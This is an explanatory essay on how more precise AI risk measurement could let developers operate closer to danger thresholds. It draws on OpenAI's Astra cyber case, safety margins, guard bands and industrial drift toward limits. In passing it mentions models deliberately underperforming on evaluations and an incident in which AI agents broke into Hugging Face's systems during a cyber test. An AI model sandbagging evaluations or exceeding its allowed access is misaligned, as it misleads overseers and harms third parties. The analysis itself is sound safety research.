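# How precise risk measurement lets AI developers operate closer to danger thresholds

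## What it means to operate close to a danger threshold

A danger threshold is a level of capability or expected harm, set by a developer or by law, that an AI model must not pass without specified safeguards. Tests of whether a model has passed a threshold are inexact, which is partly why developers sometimes put safeguards in place before they have proof that a model needs them. More exact tests would make some of this caution unnecessary. A developer could use the resulting leeway for safety, or to build more capable models and release them sooner.

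In August 2026, OpenAI staff spent a few days testing an unreleased model, Astra, on programming and computer security. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical, and that no earlier model had gone past High. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The early results did not show that Astra could do either, but they were strong enough that OpenAI concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company therefore tightened security as if the model might have that capability, and paused internal work on Astra that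 did not yet meet the new controls.

Testing continued for another three and a half weeks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so the testers built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Human experts also directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI declared the model above the threshold on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

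Suppose another model comes out next year that is just as hard to place, and by then OpenAI has a test that can place it in a day. If the model is above the threshold, OpenAI applies the safeguards as before, with less delay and argument. If it is just below, the policy no longer requires the extra controls, and OpenAI saves several weeks and a good deal of computing power. The model is as capable as it would have been under the old test, but OpenAI now knows it is below the threshold and can go ahead without those controls.

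### Thresholds, tests and risk models

Developers set out their thresholds in published safety frameworks, which also name the tests and safeguards for each threshold. The best known are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their basic rule is that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must take certain steps before going further. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

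Some thresholds describe harm instead of ability. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's is a list of things a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Developers judge how close a model is to a danger threshold by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that could cause severe harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by an industry body, describes several kinds. The simplest compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A more demanding kind tests for a particular skill that experts think attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique.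 In the most demanding kind, novices attempt a simulated attack with or without the model's help, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. Studies with human subjects are slower than automated tests, which often give only a partial picture, but they reveal more about the real danger.

All of these tests depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused to answer, deliberately did badly, or was tested in a way that didn't bring out its full ability. Anthropic (2026) records in the public history of its policy that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Still, this kind of error always understates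 what the model can do, and repeating the same test will not reveal it.

A test score then has to become an estimate of harm, and for this one needs a risk model. Anterola and colleagues use a simple one. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by each success. Subtracting the harm that would occur without AI gives the part due to the model. A further factor stands for the way the developer releases it: 1 for open access through a public interface, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model and strip out its protections.

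For an attack that must pass through several stages, P is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the ones before, so it is sensitive to small errors. In an invented example, an attack with five stages and an 80 percent chance at each succeeds about 33 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, it succeeds about 59 percent of the time. A ten-point error in the measured ability therefore changes the estimate of harm by a factor of 1.8, not counting any errors in N and h. Anterola and colleagues call their own parameter values illustrative, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

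### What a rating above the threshold costs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An uncertain test result could therefore delay work inside the company.

The Astra case shows some of the burdens of operating close to a danger threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, and the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows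 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had told the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI also expected to limit users' access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

The threshold explains only part of this. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of that incident, which did not involve Astra.

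Some thresholds are less burdensome to cross. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its first set of stronger safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but it thought the safeguards it had outlined for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

### Margin and slack

A margin is the distance an operator keeps between a system and the limit it must not pass. Anthropic's policy included one when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them.

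Suppose a danger threshold lies at 100 points on a capability scale, and the best available test can be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction. A careful developer will then treat any model that scores above 80 as though it might have crossed the threshold. If a new test is wrong by at most 5 points, an equally careful developer can accept scores up to 95. The 15-point difference is slack, the part of the margin that is no longer needed to cover measurement error.

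The developer can do several things with those 15 points:

- Build a more capable model. The next one can score 95, where before it would have had to stop at 80 or carry the extra safeguards.
- Release earlier. A model that scores 90 can go out now instead of waiting for weeks of further tests.
- Lighten the safeguards on a model it already has. Anthropic kept this possibility open for Claude Opus 4, saying that it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests put the model below the threshold.
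- Do more safety work, by moving staff and computing power from a model that turned out not to need guarding to one that does.
- Nothing. The developer can go on treating 80 as the line and accept that the margin is wider than the test requires.

A developer may well combine these, for instance by releasing a month earlier and giving part of the saving to safety research.

### The case that sharper measurement can raise risk

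The argument has five premises.

1. Developers keep a margin partly because measurement is inexact. Claude Opus 4 and Astra both fit: each company took precautions because it could not tell where its model stood.

2. Measurement is getting sharper. In the Astra case a few weeks of extra testing turned "cannot rule out" into a definite answer. Anthropic's experience points the other way. In February 2026 the company wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, while the same tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they end.

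3. Competitive pressure uses up any margin shown to be unneeded. While nobody can say how much margin is enough, a cautious manager can defend a wide one. Once a test shows that part of it is not needed for measurement error, keeping that part looks like a gift to competitors. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar drift in industrial work. Anthropic's current policy warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", though it adds that this has not happened yet.

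4. The slack goes to capability and speed more than to safety. A better model or an earlier launch brings in customers, and an accident that didn't happen brings in none. This is a claim about what companies tend to do, and there are exceptions. When OpenAI moved its suspended work to more secure systems in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

5. The old margin also protected against things the measurement does not cover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds often leave out outside factors, such as who the attackers are. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that a developer may underestimate the danger if its tests do not allow for expert attackers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and no model involved had a Critical rating.

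If all five hold, sharper measurement can leave risk unchanged or raise it. The first four are enough to leave it unchanged if developers use all of the slack for capability, because the models then move up by as much as the test has improved. Risk rises only if the fifth also holds. For example, if users connect a model to better tools after release, this might add 10 points on the invented scale that no test had measured. A model with a true level of 80 would end up at 90, but one at 95 would end up at 105, past the threshold, even though the new test had measured it correctly.

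### The case that a known limit is safer

The rival argument is that an inexact test leads developers to apply caution in the wrong places. Some harmless models get unnecessary safeguards, and some dangerous ones may get through. Each unnecessary safeguard takes people and computing power away from the models that do need watching. Delay can also reduce safety, since a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them before attackers exploit them. Better measurement lets a developer concentrate its effort on the dangerous models. It also makes self-deception harder. OpenAI responded to uncertainty by slowing down, but a company in more of a hurry could treat the same uncertainty as permission to continue.

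On this view, the protection described in the fifth premise is accidental. A margin that exists because a test is poor was not designed to cover expert attackers or better tools, and nobody knows whether it is wide enough for them. If those dangers are real, developers should study them and openly set aside a margin for them that stays in place when the test improves.

Agreement among companies and governments also bears on the third premise. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade others to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for common action. Anterola and colleagues see the same weakness from the outside. When thresholds are vague or impossible to compare, a company can adopt a weaker one and still claim to be as careful as its competitors, who then feel pressure to follow. They propose common minimum thresholds, measured in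 the same way, that outsiders could audit now and a regulator might one day enforce. A developer has less reason to exceed the limit if it can check that its competitors are staying within it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders made a proposal in this spirit, asking AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. An early objection was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures per piece of text are not comparable, because Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

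Someone who holds the rival view can accept the first two premises, and even that a developer acting alone would use its slack to increase capability. The two sides disagree about whether competitors can use the same more precise measurement to restrain one another, and whether anyone will deliberately replace the protection that the old safety margin provided by accident.

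## How measurement error sets the size of a safety margin

Assuming that the error is at most 20 points, or at most 5, is a simplification. In most real tests, small errors are common and large ones are rare, but an error of any size is possible, so no margin can cover every possible error. The developer has to choose how large a chance of crossing the threshold it will accept. The margin then depends on that choice and on how much the test's results vary.

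### The formula for the margin

Call the limit L and the test reading r. The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation, s. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), about two thirds of them are smaller than s and about 95 percent are smaller than 2s. If the developer has no other information about the model, its true level then follows a bell curve centred on r. The chance that the true level is above L depends only on how many standard deviations separate r from L:

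z = (L − r) / s

At z = 0 the reading is exactly at the limit and the chance is 50 percent. At z = 1.64 it is 5 percent. Turning the formula round gives the highest reading that keeps the chance at the accepted level:

highest permitted reading = L − z × s

The safety margin is z × s, where s is the test's measurement error and z is a multiplier that reflects how much risk the developer is willing to take. The developer still has to choose z, however precise the test is.

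In this worked example, where all numbers are illustrative, the limit is 100 and the accepted chance of exceeding it is 5 percent. With an old test that has a standard deviation of 10, the highest permitted reading is 100 − 1.64 × 10 = 83.6. With a new test that has a standard deviation of 3, it is 100 − 1.64 × 3 = 95.1. The difference of 11.5 points is the slack. A developer that uses all of it still has a calculated 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit, although its model is now much closer to the limit.

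A more cautious developer has a wider margin, and therefore more slack when the test improves:

| Accepted chance of passing the limit | z | Margin, s = 10 | Margin, s = 3 | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 16.4 | 4.9 | 11.5 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 30.9 | 9.3 | 21.6 |

An equal chance of passing the limit means equal risk only if harm starts at the limit. If harm rises steadily with capability, a model at 95 causes more harm than a model at 84, even when both are safely below the limit of 100.

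### Guard bands

Inspectors use the same rule to decide whether a manufactured part meets its specification. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) defines a guard band as the interval between the limit the part must meet and the limit the inspector applies to the reading. Guard bands are commonly two standard deviations wide, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad part to at most 2.3 percent. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021) also recommends guard bands to laboratories that check samples against legal limits.

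A guard band can also lie on the far side of the limit. Police want to be sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. OIML gives the example of a radar with a standard deviation of 2 percent and a speed limit of 100 km/h. An officer who wants to be 99.9 percent sure should ignore any reading below about 107 km/h. With a radar twice as precise, the cutoff would be about 103 km/h, and police would ticket some drivers they used to let go.

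Whether a better test loosens or tightens the rule depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that must show its model is below the threshold can go up to 83.6 with the old test and 95.1 with the new one. If a regulator instead had to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model was above the threshold, the developer could go up to 116.4 with the old test but only 104.9 with the new one, so the better test would lower its limit by 11.5 points. OpenAI and Anthropic took on the burden of proof themselves with Astra and Claude Opus 4, an arrangement under which a more precise test lets a developer go closer to the threshold.

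Guard bands cause inspectors to reject more good items. In one of OIML's examples, a factory makes resistors, of which 90 in 100 meet the specification. Using a narrow guard band, the inspectors accept 84, only one of them faulty, and reject 16, 7 of them good. Better instruments reduce both kinds of mistake. In another of OIML's examples, which has no guard band, cutting the standard deviation of the measurement to a fifth lowers the chance of accepting a bad item from about 0.1 to 0.04 percent and the chance of rejecting a good one from about 1.5 to 0.07 percent.

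This is a real point in favour of better tests, but it assumes that a test's precision doesn't affect what gets made. That assumption suits a factory, where the machine turns out the same resistors whether the inspector's meter is good or bad. But an AI developer chooses how capable to make its next model, and can aim for the highest reading the test permits. OIML notes that wrong decisions are rarer when few items lie near the limit. If a developer builds every model right up to the permitted reading, it takes the worst-case 5 percent chance each time.

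### Precision, bias and validity

The standard deviation describes precision, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A bathroom scale that shows 70.1, 70.0 and 70.1 kg on three tries is precise. If the person on it weighs 72 kg, the scale also has a bias of about 2 kg, which the owner could find by checking the scale against a known weight but not by stepping on it again.

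A test can be accurate and still lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the danger itself. Even a perfect bathroom scale is a poor guide to whether its owner is about to have a heart attack. Similarly, a written virology exam might measure a model's knowledge consistently and without bias, but not show whether the model can help a novice in a laboratory.

Precision is often the easiest of the three to improve. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging n runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of n. Averaging eleven runs of the old test therefore reduces it from 10 to about 3. Averaging does not reduce bias or change what the test measures.

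The guard-band rule deals only with precision. OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic error it knows about. The rule also leaves out risks that nobody has analysed, which reliability engineers call completeness uncertainty. These limits are reasonable for measuring resistors because a laboratory can check its meter against a reference standard, but AI developers have few such standards for their tests.

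### What an unnoticed bias does to the example

Suppose both tests read 5 points too low and nobody has noticed. Tests that fail to draw out all of a model's ability read too low, as did faulty flow meters at some nuclear reactors.

With the old test, a developer stops at a reading of 83.6. The true level is then centred on 88.6, which is 11.4 points below the limit. With a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 1.14 standard deviations away. About 13 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the true level has about a 13 percent chance of being over the limit, while the developer thinks the chance is 5 percent.

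The same steps give the result for the new test, depending on how much of the slack the developer spends:

| | Old test | New test, all slack spent | New test, half spent | New test, none spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 83.6 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| Centre of true level (reading + 5) | 88.6 | 100.1 | 94.3 | 88.6 |
| Distance below the limit | 11.4 | −0.1 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 1.14 | −0.03 | 1.89 | 3.8 |
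| Chance the developer calculates | 5% | 5% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| True chance of passing the limit | 13% | 51% | 3% | under 0.01% |

The old margin of 16.4 points could cover a bias of 5 points and still leave room for random error. The new margin of 4.9 points is smaller than the bias. A developer that operates right at the edge of the new margin therefore has about an even chance of being past the limit, while still calculating that chance as 5 percent.

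If the developer spends only half the slack, it is much safer than it was with the old test, and it has still moved up by almost 6 points. The break-even point comes from setting the true chance under the new test equal to the true chance under the old one. With b for the bias, the share of the slack that the developer can spend without being worse off than before is

1 − b / (old margin)

which here is 1 − 5/16.4, or about 70 percent. The precision of the new test drops out of the formula. A bias of 2 points would let the developer spend 88 percent, and a bias of 10 points only 39 percent. With no bias, it could spend everything and be no worse off.

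In this example, even with an unnoticed bias, the more precise test raises the danger only if the developer uses most of the extra room the test allows. Showing that developers use some of that room is therefore not enough to show that more precise measurement raises risk.

The 51 percent figure may overstate the added danger for two reasons. First, a better test may also have less bias. If the bias fell in proportion to the scatter, from 5 points to 1.5, the developer could use all the slack and the true chance of passing the limit would stay at 13 percent. Second, a more precise test leads to smaller overshoots. Among models that pass the limit, the average excess is about 5.0 points with the old test and 2.4 with the new one. Multiplying the chance by the average excess gives an expected overshoot of 0.6 points with the old test and 1.2 with the new one. By that measure the danger doubles,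 while the chance of passing the limit quadruples.

Poor validity can do the same damage as bias and is harder to allow for, because if a test misses a whole route to harm, nobody knows how large b should be.

### Whether a margin covers what nobody modelled

It may seem unfair to credit the old margin with protection against a bias that nobody had in mind when setting it. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen make a similar complaint about their fellow engineers at NASA and elsewhere in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. By law, an aircraft structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. In their account, this factor allows for loads beyond the expected ones, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design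 or misdrilled holes. If the spare strength saves a badly made part, they call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) reads the engineering literature differently. In the standard accounts he cites, safety factors compensate for unexpectedly high loads and weak materials, but also for imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Designers can often put probabilities on loads and materials, but not on the possibility that their own theory is wrong, because any calculation of that probability could be wrong too. Hansson imagines a ship that a risk analysis has shown to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. A good engineer would still install them. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both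 methods, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers that can't be given meaningful probabilities.

This is partly a dispute about what engineers intended, but a margin of 16.4 points absorbs a bias of 5 whether or not anyone meant it to. The history that Zipay and colleagues tell also weakens their case. The figure of 1.5 came from flight data gathered in the 1920s and 1930s, not from the three purposes they list. Engineers saw that aircraft with about that much spare strength were flying safely. Some of those aircraft must have had badly drilled holes and errors in their stress calculations, so the safety record behind the figure already included such faults.

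Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, calculated how much unplanned protection of this kind an older method can give. Building codes use simple models with cautious values, which on average overstate the load on a structure. The resulting protection is "hidden" because nobody counts it when setting the official safety factors. A more advanced model makes buildings safer by reducing uncertainty, but it also makes them weaker by removing the caution. For wind loads in the European code, the researchers compared the standard method with a combination of local wind data and wind-tunnel tests. With the combination, the code required only 62 percent as much strength on average, and the yearly probability of failure was 4.2 times as high.

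An additional safety factor of 1.20 on the wind load was enough to restore the original level of safety. The required strength was still only 70 percent of the old figure, so most of the saving remained. In one part of the calculation, where the old method had no built-in caution, the better model left the average strength unchanged and cut the probability of failure by a fifth. These results were calculated from assumed error distributions, not from observed building failures. The mechanism differs a little from the worked example because the old model was biased toward safety and the new one removed that bias. But the pattern is the same, in that better knowledge helped until designers used all the margin it freed.

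NASA has sometimes replaced lost margin on purpose. When its engineers accepted a factor of 1.4 for spacecraft instead of 1.5, mainly to save weight, they compensated with measures such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads during ascent. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, want to go further and keep an explicit reserve for what the risk model leaves out. In the formula this means subtracting a second term:

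highest permitted reading = L − z × s − m

The reserve, m, does not shrink when the test becomes more precise. With m = 5, the new test would allow a reading of 90.1. The developer could use 6.5 of its 11.5 points of slack, and the true chance of exceeding the limit would be 5 percent despite the bias.

The hard part is choosing m. Benjamin and colleagues used a later reconstruction of the Space Shuttle's risks to estimate what a thorough analysis would have missed at the time. Just before the 25th flight, in which the Challenger crew died, the real risk was about five times what such an analysis would have shown. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was still about three. Engineers already knew that seals could fail in the cold and that loose foam could damage the orbiter, but they had underrated both dangers. More study might have shown how serious they were, which is a reason to investigate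 such dangers directly.

New systems probably need a larger reserve, m, than established ones. Across 19 families of rockets, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7 percent over the long run. AI developers replace their models so often that few models build up a long record. A developer can defend z × s with data from its tests, but it will have little evidence for any particular value of m until something has gone wrong, so it is much easier to argue for reducing m than for reducing z × s.

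## Why organisations drift toward the limit of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents for several decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, came to believe that commercial pressure on safety margins, kept up for years, lay behind many large disasters. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) he cites court reports on the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, and the Chernobyl reactor. He argues that these accidents did not come from independent faults that happened to coincide. In his account, each organisation had moved steadily toward an accident as it tried to cut costs in a competitive market. (The market part fits Chernobyl badly, since a Soviet power station had no competitors.)

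### The three boundaries

Rasmussen pictures work as a point that moves around in a space with three boundaries:

- Economic failure. Past this boundary, the work costs more than the organisation can afford.
- Unacceptable workload. Past this one, the staff cannot keep up or refuse to.
- Acceptable performance. This is the safety boundary, beyond which accidents happen.

Managers try to avoid economic failure by asking for more output at less cost, while staff try to avoid overload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the organisation toward the limit of safe operation.

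The point can move because written procedures never cover everything, so staff have to choose how to carry out a task. They try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Variations that save time or money tend to stay in use, and they can spread without anyone deciding to lower safety. In *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) gives an example from air traffic control. A standard radio message to an arriving aircraft takes 4.7 seconds, but controllers use a shortened version that takes 3.0. With 14 messages per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving even one second per message frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour.

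Staff do not know exactly where the safety boundary is, so they work to a perceived boundary somewhere short of the real one. Rasmussen calls the distance between the two the error margin. Safety campaigns create a counter-pressure that helps maintain this margin. But the other pressures never stop, so a campaign works only for as long as the organisation continues it.

In the worked example with a limit of 100, the perceived boundary is the highest permitted reading, which was 83.6 with the old test, and the error margin is the remaining 16.4 points. Rasmussen's two pressures give a developer a reason, missing from the arithmetic, to build a model that reads 83.6 when it could stop at 60.

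### How layered defences hide their own decay

Hazardous plants usually have several independent defences, so an accident happens only if all of them fail together. Rasmussen points out that this design has a weakness, because when one defence stops working, the others still catch the problem and staff see no sign that anything has changed.

A hypothetical example shows how far this can go. Suppose a plant has ten emergencies a year and three independent defences, each of which fails in one emergency out of a hundred. All three will fail together about once in 100,000 years. If the staff switch off one defence to save time, the remaining two will fail together about once in 1,000 years. If another department then lets a second one lapse, the last will fail about once in 10 years. The plant is now 10,000 times as dangerous, yet it will probably go the next five years without an accident.

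People who remove one defence may not know that another has already gone. Before the Zeebrugge disaster, people in different places had added heavy equipment to the ferry, let trucks carry too much, taken on too many passengers and put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who took it, but none of them could see how far the others had already reduced the safety margin. Rasmussen concludes that if one mistake had not triggered an accident of this kind, another would have done so later.

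A more precise test of an AI model's capability would not reveal this kind of decay in the defences, because the test measures only the hazard they guard against.

### Rasmussen's two judgements on margins

Rasmussen doubts that widening the safety margin works. If engineers move the point at which operators lose control further away, the operators will very likely shift their behaviour towards the new limit. He cites anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard. He also mentions radar, without going into detail; the usual worry is that a captain who has radar will keep up speed in fog. Safety then depends on how likely operators are to recover at the new limit. If the redesigned system fails more abruptly than the old one, it can be more dangerous despite the wider margin.

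Rasmussen recommends identifying the boundaries, making them visible to the people who do the work, and letting those people practise coping with them. He expects this to raise output as well as safety. He argues that "operation close to known boundaries may be safer than requiring excessive margins", because wide margins tend to wear away unpredictably under pressure. He also describes risk management as a control problem and warns that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

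Critics of sharper measurement can therefore cite him on adaptation, and supporters can cite him on visible boundaries. The two judgements are consistent because he expects people to end up working near the boundary either way, and thinks this is less dangerous when they know where it is. He is also comparing a known boundary with a wide margin that he believes slowly erodes.

Rasmussen's recommendation of a visible, known boundary works only if that boundary is in the right place, as the worked example shows. Suppose a developer with the old test keeps explaining away awkward readings until its margin has shrunk from 16.4 points to 8. Its chance of being over the limit is then 21 percent, compared with 5 percent for a developer that has the new test and strictly keeps a margin of 4.9 points. But if both tests read 5 points too low, the chances are 38 percent for the developer with the eroded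 margin and 51 percent for the one with the new test.

Rasmussen wrote that his approach can succeed only if someone can identify the boundaries, and that for loosely structured work this was still a research problem. When accidents are small and frequent, people can learn from experience where the boundary lies. For very rare and very large accidents, such as a reactor meltdown, designers have to calculate it in advance, and staff must then keep to the assumptions behind the calculation. He thought that most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems had happened because companies under commercial pressure operated outside those assumptions. An AI catastrophe would resemble a meltdown in scale, but AI developers can calculate much less in advance than reactor designers can.

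The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* contrasts Rasmussen with David Woods, a safety researcher who thinks that a system has several safety limits and that crossing any of them can cause an accident. If Woods is right, a developer could know its distance from one limit precisely while coming close to another that it has not measured.

### Stretched systems and full hospitals

Lawrence Hirschhorn called the general tendency to use up improvements the law of stretched systems. In Hollnagel's wording, every system is stretched to its full capacity, and people use any improvement to achieve "a new intensity and tempo of activity". The law does not specify how fast this happens, and on its own it is more an observation than a finding.

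*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how this drift works in hospitals. The title is nuclear power slang for a boiler filling completely with water. A boiler that holds both steam and water is manageable, but when it goes solid, its behaviour changes suddenly and becomes hard to control. A hospital changes in a similar way when it runs out of free beds.

In the past, if one hospital unit was full, others could hold its patients for a while. Modern management methods and information systems then let hospitals run with less spare capacity. In one large American hospital, a patient whose operation was nearly over could not go to the recovery room because it was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for a regular ward, but the ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to fetch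 him. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Its managers coped by matching each expected discharge with the expected end of an operation, so one late relative could delay surgery.

Better information helped hospitals find and fill spare beds. But the empty beds had also protected patients against unexpected delays, and filling them removed that protection. Some staff responded by hiding beds. They might report that a bed was still being cleaned, or keep a patient who could have left until the next one needed the bed. When managers use all the spare capacity they can see, people who want a reserve have a reason to conceal it. Cook and Rasmussen explain how losing spare beds makes a hospital fragile, but they describe cases and give no accident rates, so their article doesn't show how many patients are harmed.

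They also add to Rasmussen's model an accepted limit, which an organisation sets for itself some way short of the safety boundary. People occasionally go past this limit, usually without an accident. After this happens often enough, the organisation comes to regard operating beyond the limit as normal, and the accepted limit gradually moves closer to the safety boundary. A painful and well-publicised accident tends to move it back.

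Years without an accident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose an organisation has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year if it works inside the accepted limit, and a 4 percent chance if it works outside it. Its chance of going ten years without an accident is 90 percent inside the limit and 66 percent outside, so a decade without accidents does little to show which side of the limit it is on.

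Cook and Rasmussen think the organisations that do best combine precise knowledge with a fixed limit. They cite American commercial aviation as an industry where people share an accurate picture of how close to the limit they are working. This supports the case for better measurement, provided the accepted limit does not move outward each time measurement improves.

Cook and Rasmussen also stress how far and how suddenly the operating point can move, which the formula for the margin left out. The formula treats a model's true level as fixed. If the level itself varies with a standard deviation of v, for example because people use the model with different tools, and this variation is independent of the test's error, the margin has to cover both:

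margin = z × √(s² + v²)

With v = 8 and an accepted chance of 5 percent, the old test needs a margin of 21.0 points and the new one needs 14.0, so the slack is 7.0 points instead of 11.5. A developer that overlooks the variation and goes up to a reading of 95.1 has a 28 percent chance of being over the limit at any given moment. As the test becomes more precise, variation that it cannot reduce accounts for a larger share of the necessary margin.

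*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's model into a system dynamics simulation, which follows feedback loops over time. In various scenarios, pressure for better performance made the boundary of acceptable performance drift, and the simulated organisation ended up at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce the drift he described, but it is not evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built the pressures into it.

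### Risk compensation

Drivers provide better evidence of how much of a safety gain people offset by taking more risks, because there are millions of drivers and researchers can measure their speed. This response to a safety improvement is called risk compensation, and it offsets part or all of the gain.

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews two main theories. The economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules of the 1960s that required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety equipment. Using accident data from 1947 to 1972, he concluded in 1975 that the rules had not reduced road deaths, and that some of the burden had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. He argued that drivers trade safety against speed and excitement. Safety equipment lowers the added risk of driving faster, so drivers choose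 to speed up. Peltzman's theory does not predict by how much, and it allows drivers to keep part of the safety gain.

Pedestrians are worse off under this theory, because they face faster cars without a belt to protect them. An AI developer is rather like the driver, because it would earn the profit from a more capable model while much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in his theory of risk homeostasis that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. On this theory, safety equipment has no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it also changes the target. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. If the thermometer is not very sensitive, the temperature in the house swings up and down, but the average stays the same. If the thermometer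 always reads too low, the house is always too warm.

If Wilde is right, more precise measurement alone would not change average risk, but correcting a bias in people's estimates would. People who had overestimated a danger would take more risks once they learned the truth. Wilde saw this in Sweden in 1967, when traffic switched from the left side of the road to the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. He thought drivers had expected driving on the right to be very dangerous and relaxed as they found that it was not.

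### What studies of drivers found

Reflector posts help drivers see the course of the road at night without making the car or the road any stronger, so they are a fair comparison for a better test of an AI system's risk. In a Finnish experiment, researchers put posts along 548 km of randomly chosen road sections and left 586 km without them. *Reflector posts* (Kallberg, 1993) reports that in the dark, on the poorer roads with a speed limit of 80 km/h, drivers went up to 5 to 10 km/h faster and injury accidents rose by 40 to 60 percent. The posts made little difference on better roads with a limit of 100 km/h.

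The increase may be an overestimate, because three of the roads without posts had unusually many accidents before the experiment. If those roads had had ordinary numbers of accidents, the estimated effects would have been about half as large.

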